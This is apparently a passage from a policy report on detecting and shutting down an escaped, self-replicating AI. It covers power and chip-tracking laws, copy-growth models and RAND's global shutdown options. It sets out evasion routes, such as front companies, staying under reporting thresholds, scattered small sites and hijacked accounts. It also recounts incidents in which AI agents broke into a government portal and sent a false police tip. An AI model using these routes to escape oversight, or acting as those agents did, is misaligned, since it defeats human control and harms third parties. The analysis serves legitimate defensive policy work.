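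Stolen inference also resembles the legitimate work around it. All the detectors above are designed to distinguish training from other work. If an AI ran copies of itself at a site that sells inference, a perfect detector would correctly classify the work as inference, and nobody would have a reason to investigate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as they grow more alike. It also says that there is not yet a comprehensive framework for governing inference computing.

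That leaves the amount of electricity as the main clue, but the normal amount is hard to predict. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a study of how inference loads add up across a data centre, found that simple averages miss the peaks and ramps that customers' traffic produces. On a power meter, a few extra servers at full power would look much like an ordinary rise in that traffic.

Only a large theft of computing power would stand out on a site's power meter. On the earlier estimates, 1,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro need about 0.04 MW on GB300 chips, which is 0.4% of a 10 MW site and well within normal variation. Running 100,000 copies takes about 4 MW. An operator who knew roughly how much power its customers' jobs should use would notice that much extra if the AI were using idle chips, but not necessarily if it had displaced other jobs.

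## Laws and proposals for tracking chips and large power users

Power readings and chip records help only if someone is required to keep them and someone else is allowed to read them. Most rules that come close to requiring this have other purposes, such as planning the grid, saving energy or keeping chips out of China. As of December 2026, many of these rules are still proposals.

### Energy reports and grid connections

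The European Union already requires anyone who owns or operates a data centre with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report its energy use, water use and waste heat to an EU-wide database every year. At 1 kW per chip, that is about 500 H100s, so the 0.5 MW hidden site in the earlier examples would be almost exactly at the threshold. Its operator could get below it by leaving out a few servers. The reports don't cover what the computers are doing.

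Texas's Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, covers new customers that request 75 MW or more, enough to run about 75,000 H100s. The customer must tell the utility about similar requests elsewhere in the state and about any backup generators, and must pay for the connection study. Legislators wanted to weed out speculative projects and protect the grid during shortages, so they had no reason to ask about the computing itself.

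The US government has no complete count of the electricity that data centres use. On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), its energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year and will take comments until 26 January 2027. The agency has not said whether answering would be compulsory, though in April it told senators that it planned a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). For its voluntary pilot surveys, it asked 196 companies to each report on at least one data centre, so a company with several could choose which to describe (EIA, 2026).

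Investigators couldn't use the new survey to look up a suspicious building, because the agency would publish only combined figures under a 2018 law that limits such data to statistical purposes. Congress may have created another source of data. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that Congress passed an act on 1 December requiring the agency to add computing sites to the existing Form 861.

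A bill that Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in late October would require operators to publicly disclose who owns a data centre and how much energy it uses. Operators could pay up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports (Edwards, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*, 2026).

In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform how they connect data centres and other large power users. The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. The threshold for the federal work is reportedly 20 MW, enough to power about 20,000 H100 chips, but Tech Jacks Solutions, which gives this figure, had not confirmed it from official documents.

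The operators filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM, whose grid includes Northern Virginia, wants to study new power plants and new large customers together in a one-year review, as Howland reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). FERC says it aims to get power to large users faster. If it succeeds, an escaped AI's front company would also spend less time in the queue, which would weaken premise 2 for large sites.

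PJM has been trying to set up a registry of large customers. The version Aton described in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (2026) would also have let PJM reduce those customers' power during shortages. In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's wider plan, partly because it intruded on the states' powers, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. The registry seems to have survived, since 商傳媒 reports that FERC has approved a requirement for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more. 商傳媒 also reports that North America's grid reliability body has proposed standards for data centres of that size with high-voltage connections.

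An escaped AI would find it harder to avoid a report filed by the utility than one filed by its own front company. But a site just below the registry's 50 MW threshold could power about 50,000 H100s without being listed. With GB300 chips instead, it could run 20,000 to 110,000 copies of a top model.

### Training runs, exported chips and cloud customers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of computation, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. Developers of these models must also protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The act's preamble lists models that copy themselves among the possible risks. But the duty to report falls on the company that develops the model. If an escaped AI trained a successor, there would be no such company unless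 the AI created one.

American lawmakers are considering making exported AI chips traceable. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and in November lawmakers were negotiating whether to add it to the annual defence bill. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips. The bill sets no minimum number of chips, so it could apply to a single H100, which draws about 0.001 MW.

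A location signal works by timing how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must come from a chip no more than 1,000 km away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

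The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment.

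Even a perfect location signal would do little against most escaped AIs. The bill is meant to detect chips that go to forbidden countries. It would not cover a front company that bought and used its chips in the United States, and a hijacked chip in a Virginia data centre would still show a permitted location.

Identity checks on cloud customers target rented capacity more directly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, whatever the size of the account. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. The proposal exempted American customers, so an AI could rent through an American front company. It could also hijack the account of a customer who had already passed the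 check.

| Measure | Status | Threshold | Approximate size | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | In force | 500 kW of computing equipment | 0.5 MW, 500 H100-equivalents | Data-centre owner or operator |
| Texas SB 6 | In force | 75 MW | 75,000 H100-equivalents | Customer asking for a connection |
| PJM registry | Reportedly approved | 50 MW | 50,000 H100-equivalents | Utility |
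| Federal connection rules | Under discussion | 20 MW, unconfirmed | 20,000 H100-equivalents | Not settled |
| US energy survey | Proposed | 1 MW of computing equipment | 1,000 H100-equivalents | Data-centre operator |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3–4 MW, 2,900 H100-equivalents for 100 days | Model developer |
| Chip Security Act | Bill | Any covered chip that is exported | 0.001 MW, one H100-equivalent | Depends on the mechanism |
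| Cloud identity checks | Proposed in 2024, not final by the end of 2025 | Any foreign customer | No minimum | Cloud company |

### A treaty with a limit of 16 chips

The most demanding proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kW, as much as 13 households.

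Governments would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, listing the chips' locations, types and, where available, serial numbers. They would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. The drafters expect authorities to find the largest clusters almost immediately, all clusters above 100 H100-equivalents within 100 days, and the rest over a two-year period.

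The treaty would also limit training. Using the report's earlier assumptions about chip speed, its thresholds convert as follows:

- New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. A run of that size takes about 290 H100s and 0.3 to 0.4 MW for 100 days.
- Further training of existing models would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP, or about 29 H100s and 0.03 to 0.04 MW for 100 days.
- Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval. Three H100s, drawing 0.003 to 0.004 MW, could do one in 100 days.

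Power monitoring plays only a small part in the search for chips. The drafters consider it useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but they don't think domestic authorities can rely on it even at that scale. They give it no role for smaller clusters. They expect mandatory reporting to work for clusters down to the 16-chip limit, and sales records to be very useful down to about 1,000 chips within a country.

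An escaped AI could do a lot within the 16-chip limit, since two H100 servers are enough to run DeepSeek V4 Pro. It could put two servers in each of many buildings. The treaty would forbid connecting them into one cluster, but separate copies of a model don't need to share a cluster. The drafters acknowledge that their framework concentrates on preventing training. If a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference already existed, governments would need more invasive controls.

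The limit would also have to fall as training methods improved. The proposal cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same protection, a 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one H100 after three. The proposal would therefore also restrict research into better methods. But those restrictions rely on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers, neither of which would reveal research that an escaped AI did by itself.

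### Checks inside known data centres

Other proposals deal with activity in data centres that governments already know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six ways for countries to check each other's large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips that run for months and draw at least a few megawatts.

One method uses security features built into the chips, which could keep a protected record of the chips' work. Another uses network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared jobs. A third combines sensors, such as power meters, with secure computers that rerun samples of the declared work. The other three methods rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

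The six methods are largely independent, so anyone breaking the rules would have to defeat several of them. But the technical methods aren't ready, and a determined operator could probably get around them until researchers make much more progress. The methods that rely on people need less preparation but work only if someone involved knows about the violation and is willing to report it. If an AI hijacked a data centre, the staff would probably be willing to report it but might not know it had happened.

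Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything outside. The slow link could carry the text that a model reads and writes, but not the much larger amounts of data needed to train a model across several groups.

Such a limit wouldn't stop an AI from running copies of itself on a group of chips it had taken over, but it could slow an escape. At 1.4 megabytes per second, enough to carry the output of 12,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, sending 500 GB of weights over the outside link would take about four days, and sending 5,000 GB would take about 41 days. The delay would give the developer more time to notice, if the AI had no other way out.

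### Electricity as a condition of access

Some people concerned about AI safety argue that electricity deserves more attention as a means of control. An AI model's weights are easy to copy and chips can cross borders, but a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to move. Its owner also has to deal with utilities, grid operators and permit offices, all of which could ask more questions than they do now.

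One version of this idea would require a large data centre, before it was connected to the grid, to disclose its main customers, its backup power and whether it would train models or run them. A cybersecurity or AI safety agency would check the answers, so utilities wouldn't have to judge whether a model was safe, much as an electrical inspector approves a new building before the utility turns on the power. Operators would report major changes later, and those who refused could lose their place in the connection queue or get less reliable service.

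Quebec's public utility, Hydro-Québec, already has a separate rate for businesses with at least 50 kW of cryptocurrency mining equipment, which is as much power as 50 H100s use. A customer who requests power for another purpose but turns out to be mining within five years can face different connection costs. The utility wanted to manage demand from miners, but the rule shows that a power contract can depend on the type of computing, even at a small site.

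Supporters of the idea accept that it would be weak against small, foreign or off-grid sites. It also wouldn't cover data centres already connected to the grid unless governments applied the new conditions to them too.

### What each measure would catch

The table assumes that every measure is in force and works as intended.

| Measure | Purpose-built hidden site | Rented or stolen capacity | Developer's own servers | Many small devices |
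|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reports and the US survey | Building above 0.5 or 1 MW, if its operator files | No, only the site's total energy use | No, only the site's total energy use | No |
| Texas and PJM large-load rules | Building above 50 or 75 MW, but not its purpose | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Training run, if a company declares it | Training run, if a company declares it | Serious incident, if the developer notices and reports it | No |
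| Chip location checks | Exported chips in a forbidden country | No | No | No |
| Cloud identity checks | No | Foreign customers with false identities, but not hijacked accounts | No | No |
| Draft treaty | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, if inspectors find them | Unauthorised training, perhaps other large jobs | Unauthorised training, perhaps other large jobs | No |
| Network taps and sensors | No, unless inspectors already know the site | Large undeclared jobs | Large undeclared jobs | No |
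| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes, if a helper becomes suspicious | Yes, if staff notice | Yes, if staff notice | Unlikely |
| Conditions on electricity | Large sites on the grid, if someone checks their answers | Perhaps, through lists of customers | No, the developer is the expected user | No |

The main weakness of most of these rules is that they rely on companies to file reports. An ordinary company files because it has assets to lose and officers whom a court can punish. An escaped AI's front company might have only a rented building and some servers, and a fine of $1 million a day would do little to deter a company that can vanish. A statistical agency also can't send a form to a data centre it doesn't know about.

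Filing honestly might be even safer for the AI. A front company could accurately report its 2 MW data centre and energy use, and pay its bills. None of the energy forms would require it to say whether a human was in charge.

Computing equipment spread across small sites can also stay below the thresholds. Twenty sites with 450 kW each would hold 9 MW in total, and none would reach the EU threshold. Annual reports are too slow to catch short thefts of computing time. A thousand H100s running for two weeks use about 340 megawatt-hours, which is 0.04% of the annual total at a data centre that draws 100 MW all year. The report might not arrive until months after the AI had left.

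None of the laws or proposals in the table is likely to catch an AI running on home computers and phones. According to the treaty proposal, governments probably could not monitor consumer computers, and doing so would be morally undesirable in any case.

### Objections to more tracking

The measures vary widely in cost. The proposed US survey would take each respondent about nine hours and cost a total of $1.16 million a year, according to Voltgrid News. That is about $830 per data centre, compared with $25 million for 1,000 H100s. Moving every cluster of more than 16 chips into a monitored building would cost far more. The draft treaty's supporters say that large data centres could stay where they are, owners of small clusters could use their chips remotely, and governments could offer compensation. They accept that the treaty as a whole would impose real costs on industry and give up some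 of AI's benefits.

Companies also have secrets to protect. An energy record could reveal when a developer started a large training run, and a network tap could expose its data or model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes systems that would check these records without showing them to inspectors. This would be a good solution, but many of the systems don't exist yet. The US survey protects secrecy more simply by publishing only totals, which makes it nearly useless for finding one building.

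The privacy objection is strongest against checks on small users. The proposals for large clusters largely avoid it, since few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Cloud identity checks could affect people who rent a single chip. A higher threshold would spare them, but it would also let an AI avoid the checks by opening many small accounts.

A government that can see who is computing, and where, could use that information against journalists or political opponents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends limiting the checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The draft treaty's supporters also argue that having no treaty would be worse, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence could gain far more power than any inspector. This argument persuades only people who think superintelligence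 is likely to come soon, but the safeguards are useful whether or not it does.

Strict rules in one country may move computing to another. An escaped AI could move more easily than a company, because it could rent computing abroad by the hour instead of building a new data centre. The treaty's supporters want nearly every country to join, with export controls and sanctions for those that don't, though they admit the political will is lacking. Without such an agreement, an escaped AI could avoid other countries' identity checks by renting from a cloud company in a country that has none.

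Rehman makes the more practical criticism that the Chip Security Act's inspections would be "periodic" and might not be a surprise. Owners who knew the date could move the chips before the inspectors came.

### Why weak energy records may still help

Energy records can be useful even if they miss most hidden sites, as long as they miss different ones from chip tracking. Suppose that chip tracking misses 30% of hidden sites and energy records miss 80%. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the share that escapes both is

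0.3 × 0.8 = 24%.

The energy records would then reduce the number of undetected sites by a fifth. If they failed at every site that chip tracking missed, the share of undetected sites would stay at 30%. These percentages are invented, and the real benefit depends on how often both methods fail for the same reason.

Chip tracking, energy records and cloud identity checks fail for partly different reasons. Chip tracking misses chips that were smuggled, sold under forged records or bought before tracking began, but those chips still need electricity. Energy records miss a site that generates its own power or shares a building with a factory, but the site's chips still came from one of a few producers. A stolen password gets someone past a cloud company's identity check but doesn't affect the electricity meter.

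Other failures would affect all the records at once. A very small site could stay below every threshold, and a front company could fool both the chip seller and the utility with the same convincing story. At a hijacked data centre, the chips would be where the register lists them, and a legitimate business would be paying the electricity bill. More records of these kinds would barely help in that case, so defenders would have to check what computing jobs the chips were running.

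Energy records would be most useful if someone compared them with a chip register. A warehouse that draws 5 MW around the clock and has no registered chips would be worth inspecting, even if it turned out to be a cold store. The comparison could also reveal registered chips that draw too little power. In the Super Micro case, auditors counted 2,107 servers after the real ones had allegedly been shipped to China. If the real ones were eight-chip H100 servers, that many would have drawn about 18 MW at full power, so a much smaller electricity bill would have shown that something was wrong.

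## Whether a detected AI could be cut off in time

Even if investigators know which building an escaped AI is running in, premise 5 holds only if someone with the means and authority to disconnect it does so before other copies become too numerous to remove.

### Who can disconnect what

The operator of the machines can usually stop them fastest. If the operator refuses, or is a front company for the AI, others can step in, though how they do so varies by country.

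| Who | What they can disconnect | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator | A server, a rack or the whole building, often within minutes | Has to know which machines to stop |
| Cloud provider | A customer's account and every machine it rents | The AI may have accounts with other providers |
| Utility | A building's grid supply | Backup power, and the need for a legal reason such as danger or unpaid bills |
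| Grid operator | Large customers, by instructing the utility | Its powers exist to protect the grid |
| Court | Nothing directly, but it can order companies to act or let police seize machines | Needs evidence, and has little force abroad |
| Government | Potentially any of these, under emergency powers | Officials may first have to work out which powers apply |

Some of the equipment for cutting off an AI's power already exists. Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires new electricity customers of 75 MW or more to have equipment for disconnecting them when the grid runs dangerously short of power. The same equipment would work against an AI, but the law provides for its use in a shortage.

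Cutting the grid supply doesn't stop a data centre that has backup power. Batteries carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and many sites store enough fuel for a day or two. A 50 MW site running on diesel burns about 300,000 litres a day. Police could turn away the ten tankers it would need each day, but the AI could keep working and send its weights elsewhere until the stored fuel ran out. It would be better to cut the data connections first, then shut down the grid supply, generators and batteries together.

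A quick shutdown is expensive when the AI shares a site with other customers. If an AI rents 0.5 MW at a 50 MW site, switching off the whole building also stops the other customers' 49.5 MW of work. At the earlier price of $2.40 per chip per hour, the lost rent alone is about $2.9 million a day, and one of those customers might be a hospital or a payments company. An operator who knows which racks the AI is using can switch off only those and avoid nearly all of this disruption. But if the AI has taken over the software that assigns jobs to machines, the operator can't rely on that software to find the right racks or stop them.

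Shutting down one copy of the AI does not erase weights stored elsewhere, so investigators have a reason to wait until they have traced the other copies and can shut them all down at once. However, waiting gives the AI time to make more copies.

### How fast copies could multiply

A population's doubling time is how long it takes to double. If copies double every *d* days and nobody removes any for *T* days, their number grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). Here a copy means one installation of the model on its own machine, however many tasks it handles. Ten copies that double every three days go through ten doublings in a 30-day month, so they become

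10 × 2^(30/3) = 10,240 copies.

Nobody knows the doubling time of a real escaped AI. Models have copied themselves within hours in laboratories, but onto machines that researchers had made easy to enter. Three days is a guess, and the result is very sensitive to it.

| Doubling time | Copies after 30 days, from 10 | Copies after 90 days | Share to remove each day to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
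| 3 days | 10,240 | 10.7 billion | 21% |
| 7 days | 195 | 74,000 | 9.4% |
| 14 days | 44 | 860 | 4.8% |
| 30 days | 20 | 80 | 2.3% |

The last column is calculated from the daily growth. With a three-day doubling time, the population grows by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, each day. To cancel that growth, defenders have to remove 1 − 1/1.26, or about 21%, of the copies every day.

If defenders removed 15% of the copies a day, the population would still double every ten days. At 30% a day it would shrink, but eliminating 10,240 copies would take more than ten weeks. At 50% a day, it would take about 20 days. Defenders would also have to remove every copy, because a single remaining one could become 10,000 again in 40 days.

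### The ceiling set by usable machines

The figure of 10.7 billion copies is impossible, since manufacturers had sold chips equal to only about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Growth slows as the AI runs out of machines that it can rent or break into. If *K* is the number of copies those machines can hold, a standard formula for growth with a ceiling gives

copies = K ÷ (1 + (K/10 − 1) × 2^(−T/d)).

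Suppose each copy needs a server with eight H100s and the number of copies doubles every three days. An AI limited to 1,000 chips could then run at most 125 copies, and one limited to 10,000 could run at most 1,250.

| Chips within reach | After 10 days | After 20 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58 | 112 | 124 | 125 |
| 10,000 | 94 | 560 | 1,100 | 1,250 |
| Unlimited | 101 | 1,020 | 10,240 | 10.7 billion |

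A chip shortage lowers the maximum number of copies an escaped AI could run, because few servers stand idle, owners want hijacked ones back, and suppliers prefer established customers. The 10,240 copies in the last row would need 82,000 H100s, which would cost about $4.7 million a day to rent. An AI would probably run out of money or available servers long before reaching that number.

The ceiling also limits how much the AI can multiply during a delay. If the AI can reach only 1,000 chips, the number of copies hardly changes between day 30 and day 90, although it has two more months to do harm. Without a ceiling, the number of copies grows about a million-fold over the same period. Scarcity can therefore support premise 5 even when it doesn't stop the AI from getting started.

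If there is a ceiling on the number of copies, removing too few to eliminate the AI still keeps its population below that ceiling. Removing 10% a day in this example would leave the population at a little over half the ceiling. If defenders also fixed the flaw that let the AI into each machine, the ceiling would fall.

None of this helps much against a small model that runs on gaming computers, because there are many millions of those computers. Experts disagree about how far an AI could spread across the internet. According to ABC News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Some AI experts consider that far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented.

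### How long people took to notice and to tell others

Two incidents in 2026 show how long the delay *T* can be. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. In both cases the developer took weeks to notice, then took more time to tell anyone outside the company.

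Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the first case from government emails and text messages. The Philadelphia dates come from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police site |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer noticed | By 12 August | 28 September |
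| Developer told those affected | 10 September | 7 October |
| Time to notice | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| Time to tell | At least 29 days | 9 days |

The totals are almost the same, 83 and 81 days, but OpenAI spent much more of that time preparing to tell the Australians. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. The company now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

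The recipients also responded slowly. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone there dealt with it. Staff confirmed the security flaw on 15 September, five days after the email arrived. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.

In Philadelphia, the website had marked the tip as spam, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

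Other cases also went unreported for a long time. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that a Claude model submitted a visa application to the US State Department in May and 19 more in August, but Anthropic didn't tell the department until 8 October. Nolan (2026) writes that unnamed OpenAI employees had known for weeks about agents that hijacked a German wiki, but the company confirmed the hijacking only after Reuters published the story. Sources told iTnews that OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face intrusion only after others had contained it (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*).

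If ten copies of an escaped AI had doubled every seven days over the Medicare timeline, there would have been about 2,100 by the time OpenAI noticed and 37,000 when it sent the email. The nine days it took to alert senior officials would have brought the total to about 90,000, unless the AI had run out of machines first.

These cases are imperfect guides to an AI that is trying to hide, and they could mislead in either direction. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records of billions of agent runs, and Anthropic found the false tip in its own test logs. An escaped AI on outside hardware would leave its developer no such logs, and it would have a reason to hide. Anthropic found that a separate group of hacking incidents each involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to conceal evidence.

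However, these incidents did little damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of its cases as minimal. Nobody needed an urgent warning, and the developers did not have a growing number of copies to stop. An AI that was emptying bank accounts would attract attention much sooner, and a company that knew the AI was still spreading would have a strong reason to call the authorities the same day.

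Developers have also started to monitor their models more closely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The program could cut detection time from weeks to minutes where it works, but it can't monitor a model already running somewhere else.

The time it takes to tell others may also fall. In October 2026 the White House began requiring AI companies to report such incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The announcement mentioned no penalties for companies that fail to comply, so it isn't clear how much difference the requirement will make.

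Governments might need still more time to work out that an AI was responsible. RAND, an American research institute, ran a crisis exercise in which participants advised the president on a global cyberattack. RAND reports that they learned only about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* lists identifying the attacker as a key need. The designers chose the one-week delay, so it doesn't measure how long a real investigation would take. But if the AI's copies doubled every three days, a week would multiply them by about five.

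### One 50 MW site or a million devices

Once a government has decided to shut down a 50 MW site, a small team can do it. If the operator cooperates, the work might take a few hours. If the operator refuses, police have to get in and find the generators, but the building and its 50,000 chips can't move in the meantime.

A million infected TV boxes at 5 W each would draw only 5 MW, but they would be far harder to deal with because they would belong to people in many countries, most of whom wouldn't know anything was wrong. If the infection doubled every three days, defenders would have to clean more than 200,000 boxes a day just to keep it from growing. At half an hour per box, that would take about 13,000 people working eight-hour days.

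Remote cleaning can be much faster. In August 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, took over the traffic of Qakbot, a network of more than 700,000 infected computers, and sent them a program that removed the malware. This worked because the computers accepted instructions from central servers. An AI whose copies could act independently would not need such servers, and cheap TV boxes often don't receive updates from their manufacturers.

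However, the boxes would do very little computing. At the speed Anthropic's researchers measured, a million of them would produce about 26,000 tokens per second, roughly the output of 13 busy data-centre chips. If most of the devices relied on a few computers with GPUs, as in the Toronto worm, defenders could disable those computers first.

A million gaming computers would be a much more serious problem, because they could produce as many tokens from a small model as tens of thousands of data-centre chips and could not all be turned off from one place. Premise 5 is therefore fairly strong for one large site but weak for a large number of scattered, capable machines.

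### RAND's assessment of global options

If local measures failed, a government might consider disabling computers or communications everywhere. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways to do this. The paper assumes that an AI threatens catastrophe and has spread around the world or soon will. It considers only actions with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice. It leaves out cutting power to data centres because that would be too local.

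The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids. But a strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings would shield many computers inside, and data centres may be especially well protected. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. Vermeer judges that this may not be a viable option.

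Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but modern societies depend on it for banking, traffic control, power plants and much else. The paper considers three methods.

- Networks could withdraw the routes that tell other networks how to reach them. The United States would need control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.
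- The United States could shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more tractable, because nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could simply store the numerical addresses it needed.
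- Workers could disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the cables under the sea. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. A complete shutdown is infeasible, since there are more than 1,000 exchanges as well as private links and satellites.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies that fit on one server would keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet. A shutdown would be more effective against an AI that had split one model across computers in many homes, because the parts couldn't exchange data.

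The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread through computers and use up their processing time, so fewer copies of the rogue AI could run. "Hunter/killer" programs would find copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. A program powerful enough to beat a rogue AI might also escape control.

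Hunter/killer programs might have a large advantage over a rogue AI because they could use entire data centres, while the AI would have to gather computing power from scattered machines. This advantage would be greatest while chips were scarce and the defenders held most of them.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. The study is preliminary, examines an extreme case, and has much less on an AI that is still confined to a few known sites. In that case, Vermeer expects that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. Vermeer also recommends that governments agree on plans with their partners before a crisis, so that many local shutdowns could happen quickly and together.
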